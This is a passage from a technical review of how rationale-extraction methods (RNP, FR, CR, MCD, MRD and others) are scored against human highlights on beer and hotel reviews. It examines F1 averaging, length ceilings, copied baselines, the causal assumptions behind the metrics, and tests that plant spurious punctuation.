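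Zhang and colleagues also averaged over five random seeds (training runs with different random starting points), which could lower F1 slightly for the same mathematical reason. But their scores varied so little between seeds that this would account for less than 0.1 of the 2.3 points missing from CR's F1 on Beer-Appearance.

In another of their tables, a model has a precision of 48.7, a recall of 11.7 and an F1 of 20.0. Per-document averaging cannot produce an F1 above the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall, which is 18.9 here, so the 20.0 may be a misprint. Their description of the metrics does not name an averaging rule, so per-document averaging remains an inference from the published numbers.

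The discrepancy affects the size of MRD's improvement over CR. Liu and colleagues report that MRD's F1 is 15.6 points higher on Beer-Appearance and 6.0 points higher on Beer-Aroma. If F1 is the harmonic mean in both rows, the differences are 13.3 and 3.2 points. These figures are approximate, since pooling would probably change CR's precision and recall as well. MRD still scores higher on both, but its lead on Beer-Aroma shrinks by almost half.

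The test data differ too. Zhang and colleagues scored 200 reviews per aspect against the student highlights that Bao and colleagues collected, and used a version of the data without reviews longer than 120 tokens. Liu and colleagues used the larger set with sentence-level marks. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) copied the CR rows again and put them beside new results whose F1 is the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall.

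### How the length of a selection limits F1

A model that selects much less text than the annotators marked cannot have a high recall, and one that selects much more cannot have a high precision. Let $s$ be the share of all test tokens that the model selected and $g$ the share that people annotated. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of the two, so the highest possible pooled F1 is

$$F_1^{\max} = \frac{2\min(s,g)}{s+g}.$$

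A model that selects tokens at random will have a precision of about $g$ and a recall of about $s$, which gives

$$F_1^{\text{random}} \approx \frac{2sg}{s+g}.$$

These formulas help to interpret the results for MCD, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023. MCD selects tokens that lead to the same prediction as the full text. They trained it on the original Beer-Appearance data with targets of 10%, 20% and 30% of the text, compared with an annotated share of 18.5%.

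| Share selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 | F1 of a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 94.2 | 48.4 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 12.6 |
| 20.0% | 79.3 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 96.1 | 19.2 |
| 29.7% | 59.6 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 22.8 |

MCD's F1 is highest when it selects 20% of the tokens, and much higher than at 10%, mainly because 20% is close to the length of the human annotations. At 9.5%, almost every token MCD selected was one that people had marked, but even a perfect selection of that length could not have scored above 67.9.

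Dividing F1 by its ceiling to correct for length adds nothing to precision and recall. The result equals precision when the selection is shorter than the annotation, and recall when it is longer. For example, at 9.5%, 63.9 divided by 67.9 is 94%. It is simpler to report F1 with precision, recall and the share of text that the model actually selected.

Comparing F1 scores across datasets or rationale lengths can be misleading without knowing how much text people marked and how much the model selected. On Hotel-Location, where people marked 8.5% of the text, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 54.4 for MRD when it selects about 10% of the text and 39.5 when it selects about 30%. The highest possible scores at those lengths are 93.4 and 44.9, so the lower score is much closer to its maximum. The model selecting about 30% found 88% of the annotated tokens, compared with 58% for the model selecting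 about 10%.

Small differences in rationale length can also decide close comparisons. With a 30% target on Beer-Appearance, MRD has an F1 of 73.5 and MCD 73.4. MCD found more of the annotated tokens (95.6% against 93.3%), but MRD selected less of the text (28.6% against 29.7%), and its higher precision made up the difference. Length explains little of MRD's largest improvement over MCD, which is with a 10% target on Beer-Palate. There, MRD selected 10.1% of the text and has an F1 of 63.5, while MCD selected 9.4% and has an F1 of 53.1. If MCD had selected as much text as MRD with unchanged precision, its F1 would have been about 54.7.

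The ceiling formula assumes that a model can select more from some documents and less from others. A model that selects about the same share of every document has a lower ceiling. For example, if two documents of 100 tokens each have 5 and 30 annotated tokens, a model that selects 10 tokens from each can match at most 15 annotated tokens. Its pooled F1 is then at most 0.55, while the formula gives a ceiling of 0.73.

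F1 can also reward selecting extra tokens that are probably wrong. Adding a token raises the expected F1 whenever the probability that the annotator marked it is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.60 would therefore raise its expected score by adding any token with a better than 30% chance of being correct, even though most such tokens might be wrong. Choosing what share of tokens to select by maximising F1 may therefore produce rationales with many irrelevant words.

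Selecting the whole text gives a recall of 100% and an F1 of $2g/(1+g)$, which is 31.2 on Beer-Appearance. Any published score near or below that number deserves a closer look. Random selection is also a weak baseline when the position of the annotated text is predictable. Zhang and colleagues note that the first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance, so a rule that selects the opening words of every review would probably score far above chance on Beer-Appearance. This baseline takes almost no work to include.

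### Checking the shares in a published table

Pooled scores must also satisfy $P \cdot s = R \cdot g$, because both sides equal the overlap as a share of all tokens. For MCD at 9.5%, both products are about 895 when all four numbers are percentages. Readers can use this equation to check a row of a table without access to the model.

The results that Liu and colleagues copied in 2023 include those for INVRAT, the method Chang and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Rationalization*. On Beer-Appearance, the copied precision is 42.6, the recall is 31.5 and the stated share of text selected is 10%. With 18.5% of the text annotated, those scores imply that the model selected 13.7%. The implied shares for aroma and palate are 14.8% and 16.2%. The model may have selected more than the stated share, the scores may be per-document averages, which need not satisfy the equation used here, or the test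 reviews may have been different. The selected share affects the comparison because the F1 ceiling on Beer-Appearance is 70.2 at 10% selected and 85.1 at 13.7%.

The same check shows an inconsistency in the 2025 results of Liu and colleagues. Their new method, N2R, selects tokens that produce a large internal signal in the network. With BERT on Beer-Appearance, it has a precision of 79.7 and a recall of 36.3 when it selects 10.8% of tokens, which implies that people had annotated 23.7% of the text. The same paper's results for models without BERT imply 18.5%, the figure for the usual test set. The BERT models may have received different reviews, or splitting the text into subword tokens may have changed the shares. Either way, N2R's F1 of 49.9 is not directly comparable with the 54.6 that MRD achieved with BERT, because a larger annotated share lowers recall for a selection of the same length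 and precision.

### Copied and rerun baselines

Researchers judge a new method by how far it improves on older ones, so their scores matter as much as its own. The usual baseline is RNP, the original design by Lei and colleagues. In 2023, Liu and colleagues copied RNP's beer scores from the paper that introduced Inter_RAT, a later method for reducing the effect of spurious correlations. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reran RNP. The table gives the F1 scores from both papers on the original, correlated beer data.

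| Aspect and target share | RNP, copied in 2023 | RNP, rerun in 2024 | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 23.6 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Appearance, 20% | 42.0 | 73.5 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Appearance, 30% | 30.5 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Aroma, 10% | 37.6 | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Aroma, 20% | 43.5 | 67.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Aroma, 30% | 36.4 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| Palate, 10% | 24.0 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
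| Palate, 20% | 27.8 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Palate, 30% | 22.6 | 34.0 | 42.9 | 43.0 |

Rerunning the baseline raised its F1 by 36.4 points on appearance at 10%. By comparison, Liu and colleagues' headline improvements were at most 13.7 points for MCD over the best earlier method and 10.4 points for MRD over MCD. MCD's average lead over RNP across the nine settings is 30.8 points with the copied scores and 7.0 with the rerun ones. On palate at 10%, the lead shrinks from 29.1 points to 0.7, less than either method's standard deviation across seeds.

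The two sets of RNP scores could differ because of tuning, data preparation or the balance of classes in training. The copied rows omit classification accuracy, which would have helped show whether RNP had failed to learn the task at all. The copied scores for appearance with 30% of the text selected are slightly lower than the 31.2 from selecting everything.

Liu and colleagues copied results from earlier papers because some of the older methods need very careful tuning, and they considered it fairer to use published results. This protects a baseline from a careless rerun, but only if the earlier researchers ran the baseline well. RNP was also a baseline for the Inter_RAT researchers, who had an interest in their own method's success.

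Mixing copied and newly run scores in one table creates a further problem. The 2024 comparison has new scores for RNP but still uses copied ones for Inter_RAT on the beer data. As a result, plain RNP outperforms Inter_RAT in eight of the nine settings, although Inter_RAT is meant to correct RNP's weakness. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues has newly run scores for both, and RNP leads again on Beer-Appearance, by 66.5 to 51.4 with about 15% of the text selected. But the tuning was still uneven, because Liu and colleagues tuned RNP's settings by hand but kept Inter_RAT's original settings on the beer data, adjusting only the selected share.

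### Random seeds and test documents

An average over several training runs can hide a run that failed completely. For RNP on aroma at 10%, Liu and colleagues report a mean F1 of 43.5 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.7. Four runs with an F1 of about 54 and one with an F1 near zero would produce almost exactly these figures. If so, RNP usually does better than its mean suggests but sometimes fails, and MCD's lead of 22.3 points partly reflects more reliable training. Reporting the score of each run would show whether this happened.

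The spread over seeds also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test documents. Suppose the difference between two models' F1 scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across documents. With 200 documents, the standard error of the average difference is about 2.1 points. On Hotel-Cleanliness at 10%, the F1 scores of RNP, MCD and MRD are 35.6, 35.9 and 36.6, so a test set of 200 reviews may well be too small to rank them. (The highest score in that comparison, 37.6, belongs to NIR, an older method that adds noise to the selected text.)

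A paired bootstrap can estimate this uncertainty for either kind of average. The evaluator draws documents at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then scores both models on the sample and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate confidence interval. Each sample must contain the same documents for both models, since some documents are hard for every model.

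### Encoders, penalties and tuning

The beer results in the table of copied and rerun baselines come from models built on gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that read a text one word at a time. Liu and colleagues also compare GRUs with two pretrained language models, ELECTRA and BERT. The F1 scores below are for decorrelated Beer-Appearance, where the models select a share of tokens close to the share humans annotated. In FR, the extractor and the predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numerical representations.

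| Encoder | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 72.3 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| ELECTRA | 13.7 | 14.6 | 85.2 |
| BERT | 14.7 | 29.8 | 87.1 |

Replacing the GRU with BERT lowers RNP's score by 57.6 points. FR leads MCD by 2.7 points with GRUs but trails it by 57.3 with BERT. When the selected and annotated shares of tokens are equal, random selection has an F1 equal to that share, here about 18.5. RNP with BERT scored below that, which suggests that it consistently selected something other than the sentences about appearance.

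The scores for RNP and FR in this table are again copied. BERT does not always have such a drastic effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RNP with BERT reached a precision of 40.0 on appearance, about twice the annotated share of 19.2%. Liu and colleagues write that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning and that the obstacles "remain mysterious". They recommend testing claims about rationale methods on small models until researchers understand the problem. Small models make sense for comparing training criteria under controlled conditions, but a good score with GRUs is weak evidence about a BERT classifier that someone intends to use.

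Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about how much tuning can matter. In their first comparison, CR beat FR on palate, with an F1 of 26.5 against 22.4. They had trained FR with a higher learning rate than CR because the lower rate somewhat reduced FR's accuracy. When they lowered FR's learning rate to a fifth of its original value, its F1 on palate rose to 31.8 and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.0%, putting it ahead of CR on both measures. FR also improved on appearance and aroma but remained behind CR.

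In another of their experiments, they added punctuation correlated with the label to the training reviews. With the lower learning rate, FR's F1 on aroma rose from 27.0 to 42.7, above CR's 37.8, while its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 65.3%. Evaluators who pick settings by accuracy would therefore rank the two methods in the opposite order from those who pick by overlap. Accuracy is the usual criterion when there are no human marks for training. Choosing by overlap requires human marks, so the comparison is fair only if every method gets the same opportunity to use them, and the documents used for tuning must not appear in the test set.

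The penalty for fragmented selections also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues first trained all the methods without it, then added it. CR's F1 on appearance rose from 28.0 to 39.0, and RNP's from 20.0 to 25.2. Human annotators tend to mark whole phrases or sentences, and the penalty favours continuous text, so some of the increase may come from selections having a form more like that of human annotations. A model trained with the penalty has an advantage over one trained without it.

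### Reporting checklist

- Give the dataset version, the number of test documents in each class and the share of their tokens that people annotated.
- State whether precision, recall and F1 are pooled or per-document averages. If there is room, print both.
- Explain how you scored documents without human marks and documents in which the model selected nothing, and say how many there were of each.
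- Print the share of text that each model actually selected, not only the target, and put precision and recall beside F1.
- Give the highest possible F1 for that share, along with the scores for selecting at random, selecting everything and selecting the opening words.
- Compare models at the same selected share, and preferably at several.
- Rerun the baselines on the same documents with the same encoder and penalties. If you have to copy a score, mark it, name its source and recompute F1 from the printed precision and recall as a check.
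- Describe how much tuning each method received, and whether you chose its settings by accuracy or by overlap with human marks.
- Report the score of every training run, and give a confidence interval over test documents for the difference between models.
- Report classification accuracy on the same documents.
- Publish the selected tokens for every test document, so that others can recompute the scores with a different average or a different set of marks.

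## Why overlap is argued to measure causality rather than correlation

Precision and recall measure how closely the words a model selects match the words people marked. Treating them as measures of causality requires an argument that the marked words determine the label. Liu and colleagues (2023) made this argument in one sentence about their metrics, which Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated word for word. The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

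1. Annotators assign the label by observing the features of the text that cause it.
2. Annotators mark those features.
3. Therefore, a model whose selection agrees with the marks has selected features that cause the label.

The sentence leaves out the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because an annotator could judge a review by one passage and mark another.

### The assumed causal graph

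In 2023, Liu and colleagues supported the first premise with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They divide a beer review into comments on aroma, taste and appearance, plus material that expresses no opinion, such as the colour of the bottle. Only the aroma comments have an arrow to the aroma label. The taste comments still predict that label because they share a hidden cause with the aroma comments. For example, a reputable brand tends to make beers that both taste and smell good. The relevant part of the graph is

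$$T \leftarrow U \rightarrow A \rightarrow Y,$$

where $U$ is the brand's quality, $T$ and $A$ are the taste and aroma comments, and $Y$ is the aroma label. The route from $T$ back to $U$ and then forward to $Y$ is called a backdoor path. It makes $T$ and $Y$ correlated although $T$ does not cause $Y$.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small calculation. Every variable is 0 or 1, with 1 standing for a reputable brand, a favourable comment or a positive label. Half of the brands are reputable, and each effect matches its cause 90% of the time. If the taste comment is favourable, the brand is reputable with probability 0.9, so

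$$P(A=1 \mid T=1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid T=1) = 0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756.$$

A favourable taste comment therefore goes with a positive aroma label 75.6% of the time. But if an editor replaced every taste comment with a favourable or unfavourable one at random and left the rest of the review alone, the label would be positive half the time, whichever kind of comment was inserted. If the editor replaced the aroma comments instead, the label would be positive for 90% of the reviews with a favourable comment and 10% of the others. In the graph, calling the aroma comment the cause means that replacing it changes how often the label is positive.

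### Why accuracy does not separate the two

In this example, a classifier that reads the aroma comment is right 90% of the time and one that reads the taste comment 75.6% of the time. The classifier that reads the right comment is more accurate here, but the gap depends on how closely the two comments are related. If each comment matched the brand 99% of the time instead of 90%, the taste comment would predict the aroma label with 88.4% accuracy. With 200 test reviews, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 2 points, so an evaluator could not reliably tell the two classifiers apart. In the example by Chang and colleagues, several comments predict the label equally well, so accuracy could not distinguish between them even with unlimited data.

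Overlap doesn't have this problem. A model that selects only taste comments shares no tokens with marks on the aroma comments, however well taste predicts the label. This distinction only requires the marks to be on the right aspect, which is much less than the full causal argument requires.

Accuracy can also be high when the selected words have no connection with the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained an extractor to select a random tenth of each beer review, with no incentive to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments was still about 95% accurate on the aroma label, close to a classifier trained on full reviews. The full-review classifier was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real opinion about aroma. The first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of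 the label.

That predictor did not generalise well to the validation reviews, so an evaluator who checked accuracy on new text would probably have noticed the problem. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on training accuracy. Correlated aspects are a better reason to doubt accuracy on new text, because the correlation is usually present in the test reviews too.

### D-separation and the theorem

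Liu and colleagues use d-separation, a rule for determining from a causal graph which variables become independent once others are known. Two variables become independent if the known variables block every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction.

- In a chain ($\rightarrow o \rightarrow$) or a fork ($\leftarrow o \rightarrow$), knowing the middle variable $o$ blocks the path.
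- In a collider ($\rightarrow o \leftarrow$), the path is already blocked, and knowing $o$ or any of its effects can open it.

If the known variables block every path between two variables, they d-separate them, and the two are independent given what is known. In the beer example, the path from the taste comment $T$ to the label $Y$ contains a fork at the brand and a chain at the aroma comment $A$, and knowing the aroma comment blocks it. With a favourable aroma comment, the label is positive with probability 0.9 whether the taste comment is good or bad. Knowing the taste comment does not block the arrow from $A$ to $Y$, so the aroma comment still changes the probability of a positive label from 0.1 to 0.9.

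The same reasoning applies to degeneration, at least in the graph. Suppose an extractor selects a dash only from negative reviews. The aroma comment affects both the label and whether the extractor selects the dash. This structure is a fork, so knowing the aroma comment removes the correlation between the dash and the label.

Let $R$ be the set of all direct causes of the label in the text, $Z$ the selected text and $X_{-Z}$ the unselected text. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the label has no causal effect on the text,

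$$Z \text{ d-separates } X_{-Z} \text{ from } Y \iff R \subseteq Z.$$

The left-to-right direction holds because a direct cause has an arrow straight to the label, with no variable in between that could block the path. If the extractor left out a direct cause, the unselected text and the label would remain connected, so d-separation requires every direct cause to be in the selection.

To prove the theorem from right to left, consider any path from an unselected word to the label. If the path's last arrow points into the label, that arrow comes from a direct cause of the label. The extractor has selected this cause, so it blocks the path. If the last arrow points out of the label, the path can stay open only if the label affects something in the text, which the theorem's assumption rules out.

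The theorem allows the selection to include more than the causes. The aroma and taste comments together also satisfy its condition, and so does the entire review, since it leaves no unselected text that could depend on the label. If the human marks match $R$ exactly, the condition is equivalent to 100% recall and does not limit precision. Liu and colleagues rely on the sparsity penalty for precision. Zhang and colleagues make it a separate goal by requiring "efficiency", meaning that the rationale contains no redundant features, as well as "non-spuriousness".

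The penalty can also make the condition impossible to meet. If the causes take up more of the text than the model is allowed to select, the model must leave some out, and the theorem does not determine which to keep.

### From the theorem to MCD and MRD

The theorem suggests a training goal, which is to choose the selection so that the unselected text says nothing further about the label. The MCD criterion (minimum conditional dependence) expresses this in terms of probabilities:

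$$Y \perp X_{-Z} \mid Z \;\iff\; P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y \mid X) \;\iff\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X) \,\|\, P(Y \mid Z)\big) = 0.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The true distributions are unknown, so Liu and colleagues train one predictor on both the full text and the rationale and use its outputs as estimates. They then train the extractor to make the two outputs match, subject to the penalties for length and fragmentation.

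The MRD criterion (maximum remaining discrepancy), from the 2024 paper, looks at the text that remains after the rationale is gone. Removing the taste comment leaves the aroma comment in place, so the probability of the label does not change. The same is true of removing irrelevant text. Removing the aroma comment does change it. The extractor therefore maximises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X) \,\|\, P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big).$$

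Applying each criterion to the 0.9 example gives these values in bits, averaged over reviews. Higher is better for MMI and MRD, and lower is better for MCD.

| Selected text | MMI | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Taste comment | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Aroma comment | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Aroma and taste comments | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

The MMI and MCD values in each row add up to 0.531, the information in the full text, because the average divergence in MCD equals $H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X)$ and the dataset fixes the second term. With exact probabilities, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising mutual information. In this form the two criteria have the same best selection, although Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative to MMI. MCD's higher overlap scores must therefore come from how the networks learn, for example from training the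 predictor on full reviews as well. Liu and colleagues attribute MCD's faster training to avoiding many local optima, which are selections that no small change improves.

The table also supports the main argument for MRD. Under MMI and MCD, the taste comment scores better than irrelevant text, so an extractor that starts on irrelevant text may move to the taste comment and stay there. Under MRD both score zero, and only the aroma comment improves the score.

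But MRD ignores the taste comment only while the aroma comment remains. Once the extractor has removed the aroma comment, the taste comment is the best remaining clue to the label, and removing it too raises the score from 0.333 to 0.531. The 2024 analysis does not cover this case because it lets the extractor choose only one kind of feature at a time. MRD therefore rewards adding spurious features when the length target leaves room for more than the causal text.

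Repetition creates another gap between the theorem and training. Liu and colleagues discuss a restaurant review containing "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", where either half is enough to indicate a positive verdict. They use the example to criticise MMI, but the divergence in MCD is also close to zero once an extractor has selected one half, so training can stop with only half of the causes selected. Low recall in such a case does not mean that the selected words are spurious.

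The theorem's other gap is that it treats the selection as a fixed set of features, while a real extractor chooses different words in each review. In 2025, Liu and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had overlooked this. The difference makes degeneration possible. If the extractor passes on the label by selecting full stops only from positive reviews, $P(Y \mid Z)$ can equal $P(Y \mid X)$ even though the selection contains no cause of the label. MCD has some protection because its predictor also learns from full reviews, where full stops occur in both classes, but this protection doesn't come from the theorem.

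### Does the text determine the label?

In the beer data, the drinkers rated the beers, and McAuley and colleagues write that a user's opinion is presumably influenced by a beer's look, smell, taste and feel. The first premise therefore fits neither the drinkers, who based their ratings on the beer, nor the annotators, who assigned no ratings.

In a more realistic graph, the beer's actual smell affects both the aroma comment and the rating, and the brand affects the smell and the taste comment. No part of the text causes the rating in this graph.

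Suppose every link again has a strength of 0.9, and the aroma comment is favourable. The rating is then positive with probability 0.881 if the taste comment is also favourable, but 0.631 if it is not. In the graph that Liu and colleagues assume, both probabilities would be 0.9. The taste comment is still informative here because the aroma comment reports the smell imperfectly, and the taste comment helps to correct it. Training an extractor with MCD would therefore favour selecting both comments, even though the annotators marked only one.

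The theorem does not apply to this graph because its proof assumes that every direct cause of the label is in the text. Zhang and colleagues state a similar assumption for their own method, writing that it means "our text already contains all information". Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026) avoid the assumption in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, where they studied over 600,000 reviews of American schools and treated what reviewers mention as a proxy for the school's real attributes.

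Writing a review might still influence the rating, if the reviewer lists good and bad points before reaching a verdict. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish such reviews from those in which the writer justifies an initial feeling. They estimated the sentiment of each sentence, then classed the review as driving the rating if the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and the rating as driving the review if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. The second rule comes from psychological research on how people remember experiences.

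| Reviews | Text drives rating | Rating drives text |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 54% | 46% |
| Mobile apps | 39% | 61% |

These results are weak evidence about the true proportions. Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers how they had reached their ratings, and a measure that did not work could also produce a roughly even split. The method also has no category for reviews in which the experience caused both the text and the rating. Still, the assumption that the text always comes first would be hard to justify.

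The best reply is to apply the argument to a different label, the verdict of someone who has only read the review. The text is this person's only information about the beer, which makes the first premise much more plausible. Zhang and colleagues describe such a labeller, who marks the important passages while reading, then goes back to them to make a judgement. An evaluator could ask readers to label the test reviews and keep only those where the reader and the drinker agree. The students who annotated the hotel reviews did something similar, since they could reverse labels that seemed wrong.

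This fixes the test labels but not the training labels, which would still come from the people who wrote the reviews. Even without new labels, overlap can support the weaker claim that a model selected evidence about the right attribute, because the aroma comment is the most direct evidence in the text about how the beer smelled.

### Can the label affect the text?

The theorem also assumes that the label has no effect on the text. Liu and colleagues consider this natural because most datasets are made by collecting texts and then labelling them, and annotators do not edit the texts afterwards. They give two exceptions. One is a synthetic image dataset in which a person labels an image and then edits it to suit the label. The other is data collected over time, where earlier labels change how researchers collect later data.

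Beer reviews may be another exception, because a drinker can decide on a rating before writing. In Chang and colleagues' graph of the same data, the aroma score influences the reviewer's overall comment. In their numerical example, the aroma comment and the overall comment each match the score 90% of the time. If the aroma comment is favourable, the probability of a positive score is 0.988 when the overall comment is also favourable and 0.5 when it is not. The overall comment is therefore still highly informative after the extractor has selected the aroma comment, which is the only cause of the score.

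Only one direction of the theorem holds in such cases. A selection that d-separates the rest of the text from the label still contains all the direct causes. But a selection that contains all the direct causes can now fail to d-separate the rest of the text from the label, so MCD may favour adding text that is an effect of the label.

This objection damages the training criterion more than the metric, because the annotators' marks do not depend on the theorem. If annotators mark only the comments about smell, a model that also selects the overall comment loses precision, as it should.

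### Do the marks identify causes?

The second premise is that annotators mark the features that led to the label. But the beer annotators only marked which topic each sentence was about, although *EDUCE* (2019), a paper on explaining classifiers through learned concepts, calls these annotations "gold rationales".

One can answer that the causal graph has the same level of detail as the marks. It treats all the aroma comments as a single variable, so the annotators only had to find those comments, and the two experts agreed almost perfectly on where they were. The marks can show that a model selected taste instead of aroma, but not which words within a sentence matter. For example, "malty cherry whiff" and "smoky bars" are both in the marked passage. Changing the first to "wet cardboard whiff" would probably change the aroma label a reader gives, while changing the second to "noisy bars" would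 make little difference.

Another difficulty is that annotators who mark reasons instead of topics may not know why they reached a judgement. The students who highlighted beer and hotel reviews saw the label first, so their highlights may justify a verdict that someone else had reached. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) offers some indirect evidence of how much causal judgements vary. It reports that people who judged how likely an event was, given a set of articles, disagreed widely because they interpreted the context differently. Agreement improved when the researchers added a chain of explanations. This is only weak support for the objection, because judging whether a hotel reviewer liked the room is a much easier task.

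If annotators marked only enough tokens to justify the label, a recall of 100% does not mean that the model found every cause.

The best reply to both difficulties is to test the marks. *AutoCAD* (2022), a paper on generating altered training examples, includes such a test for rationales that a model selected. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained one classifier with a random share of the rationale tokens hidden and another with the same share of other tokens hidden. Accuracy fell much more when they hid rationale tokens, including on test data from other sources. The token F1 between these rationales and human marks was only 0.46, so a selection can pass such a test with moderate overlap.

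Applying the same procedure to human marks would show that the marked words are informative, but not that they are causal, because hiding a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy. Performance on data from other sources is better evidence of causality if the spurious correlations are weaker in that data.

An experiment with readers would be more direct and wouldn't require anyone to explain their own reasoning. One group would label the original reviews, a second would label versions with the marked passages replaced by neutral text, and a third would label versions with unmarked passages of similar length replaced. If only the second group's labels differed from the first group's, the marked passages would be causes of the readers' labels, and there would be little sign of unmarked causes.

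### From the label to the model's output

If both premises held, high overlap would show that a model had selected causes of the label. But the true label and the annotators play no part in producing a trained model's output, so the annotations cannot show which selected tokens affected the prediction. For example, a predictor that receives "malty cherry whiff" might respond only to "cherry", or to the number of words selected.

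MRD is an especially clear example of the separation between explaining a label and explaining a model's predictions. Its predictor trains on the full text and on what remains after removing the rationale, but never on the rationale alone. The selected words may explain the label very well, but the predictor hasn't been trained to work from them. Using them to explain predictions would first require training a predictor on them.

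Finding what causes the model's output requires experiments on the model, which don't need human annotations. An evaluator can change the selected words while keeping the mask fixed and see whether the prediction changes. The evaluator must also change unselected words and let the extractor choose again, because text outside the rationale can affect the prediction by changing the mask.

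## Testing whether the score detects reliance on spurious features

Researchers can test the score by adding a false clue to the training texts. Because they choose the clue, they know which tokens are spurious without asking annotators. If the score detects reliance on the clue, F1 should fall when a model learns to select it.

### Planted punctuation

Chang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on film reviews. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of every sentence, usually a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones. The punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in half of the training reviews and 70% in the other half. They reversed the pattern in the test reviews, so the punctuation matched 10% or 30% of the time. RNP selected the planted punctuation in 78.2% of the test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. INVRAT, whose training data identified which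 half each review came from, never selected it and was 87.1% accurate. The experiment did not use human annotations, so it could not show how selecting the punctuation affects F1.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the test to beer reviews, which do have human annotations. They added a comma or full stop to the start of each training and validation review, and this token matched the label 80% of the time. They then measured the share of planted tokens that each model selected in the validation reviews. They call this share the false discovery rate, a term that usually means the share of selections that are wrong. They computed F1 on test reviews without planted tokens. Every model used BERT and selected its top 10% of tokens.

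The table compares these results with the F1 scores of the same methods after training on clean reviews. VIB limits how much information the rationale can carry, and A2R adds a second predictor that uses the whole text with soft weights.

| Method | Aroma: planted tokens selected | F1, clean training | F1, planted training | Palate: planted tokens selected | F1, clean training | F1, planted training |
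|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4% | 27.6 | 18.4 | 55.7% | 22.8 | 18.6 |
| VIB | 97.6% | 30.1 | 20.1 | 23.2% | 23.6 | 21.6 |
| A2R | 60.7% | 29.8 | 26.8 | 39.7% | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| FR | 41.2% | 28.0 | 27.0 | 11.6% | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| INVRAT | 40.3% | 28.3 | 27.9 | 7.2% | 23.8 | 22.5 |
| CR | 37.9% | 39.0 | 37.8 | 3.0% | 26.5 | 23.8 |

The aroma results give the score some support. RNP and VIB selected almost every planted token and lost 9 to 10 points of F1, while the other four methods lost 3 points or less. VIB had the second-highest F1 after training on clean data and the second-lowest after training on data with planted tokens.

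The palate results are less encouraging. RNP selected 55.7% of the planted tokens and CR only 3.0%, but their F1 scores differ by just 5.2 points, and the gap was already 3.7 points after clean training. A high F1 also doesn't rule out reliance on the clue. On aroma, CR has by far the best F1 and lost only 1.2 points, although it selected more than a third of the planted tokens.

### Why F1 moved so little

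The main reason is that the test reviews contained no planted tokens. A model that had learned to select the planted comma had none to select, so its F1 could fall only indirectly, if relying on the comma during training had kept it from learning to find the comments about aroma or palate.

Planting the tokens in the test reviews too would have made little difference to F1, because one token is a small part of a rationale. If a planted token replaces an annotated one, the overlap falls by one and F1 falls by $2/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of selected and annotated tokens. The palate reviews average about 91 tokens, of which a model selects about 9 and people marked about 11.5, so losing one annotated token lowers F1 by 9.7 points. But only a quarter of the tokens RNP selects on palate are annotated, so a swap lowers F1 by about 2.4 points on average. RNP selects the planted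 token 55.7% of the time, so the average drop over the whole test set would be about 1.4 points.

Precision can barely change when a model learns to rely on spurious features. RNP's precision on aroma was 44.2 after training on clean data and 44.1 after training on data with planted tokens, although it had learned to select 97.4% of those tokens. Its recall fell from 20.7 to 12.3, which accounts for the drop in F1.

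Other factors can change F1 more than the planted punctuation does. Lowering FR's learning rate in this experiment raised its aroma F1 by 15.7 points, which is more than the punctuation lowered any method's score. The palate scores also vary between training runs. RNP fell by 4.2 points on palate, less than twice the standard error over five seeds, and by 9.2 points on aroma, more than four times the standard error.

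On aroma, accuracy on the clean test reviews revealed reliance on the planted tokens about as well as F1 did. Accuracy was lowest for RNP (79.0%) and VIB (80.2%), and highest for CR (85.0%). Relying on the planted tokens no longer helped because the clean reviews didn't contain them. Ordinary test reviews still contain correlated aspects, so relying on those can still help accuracy.

### Starting from a skewed extractor

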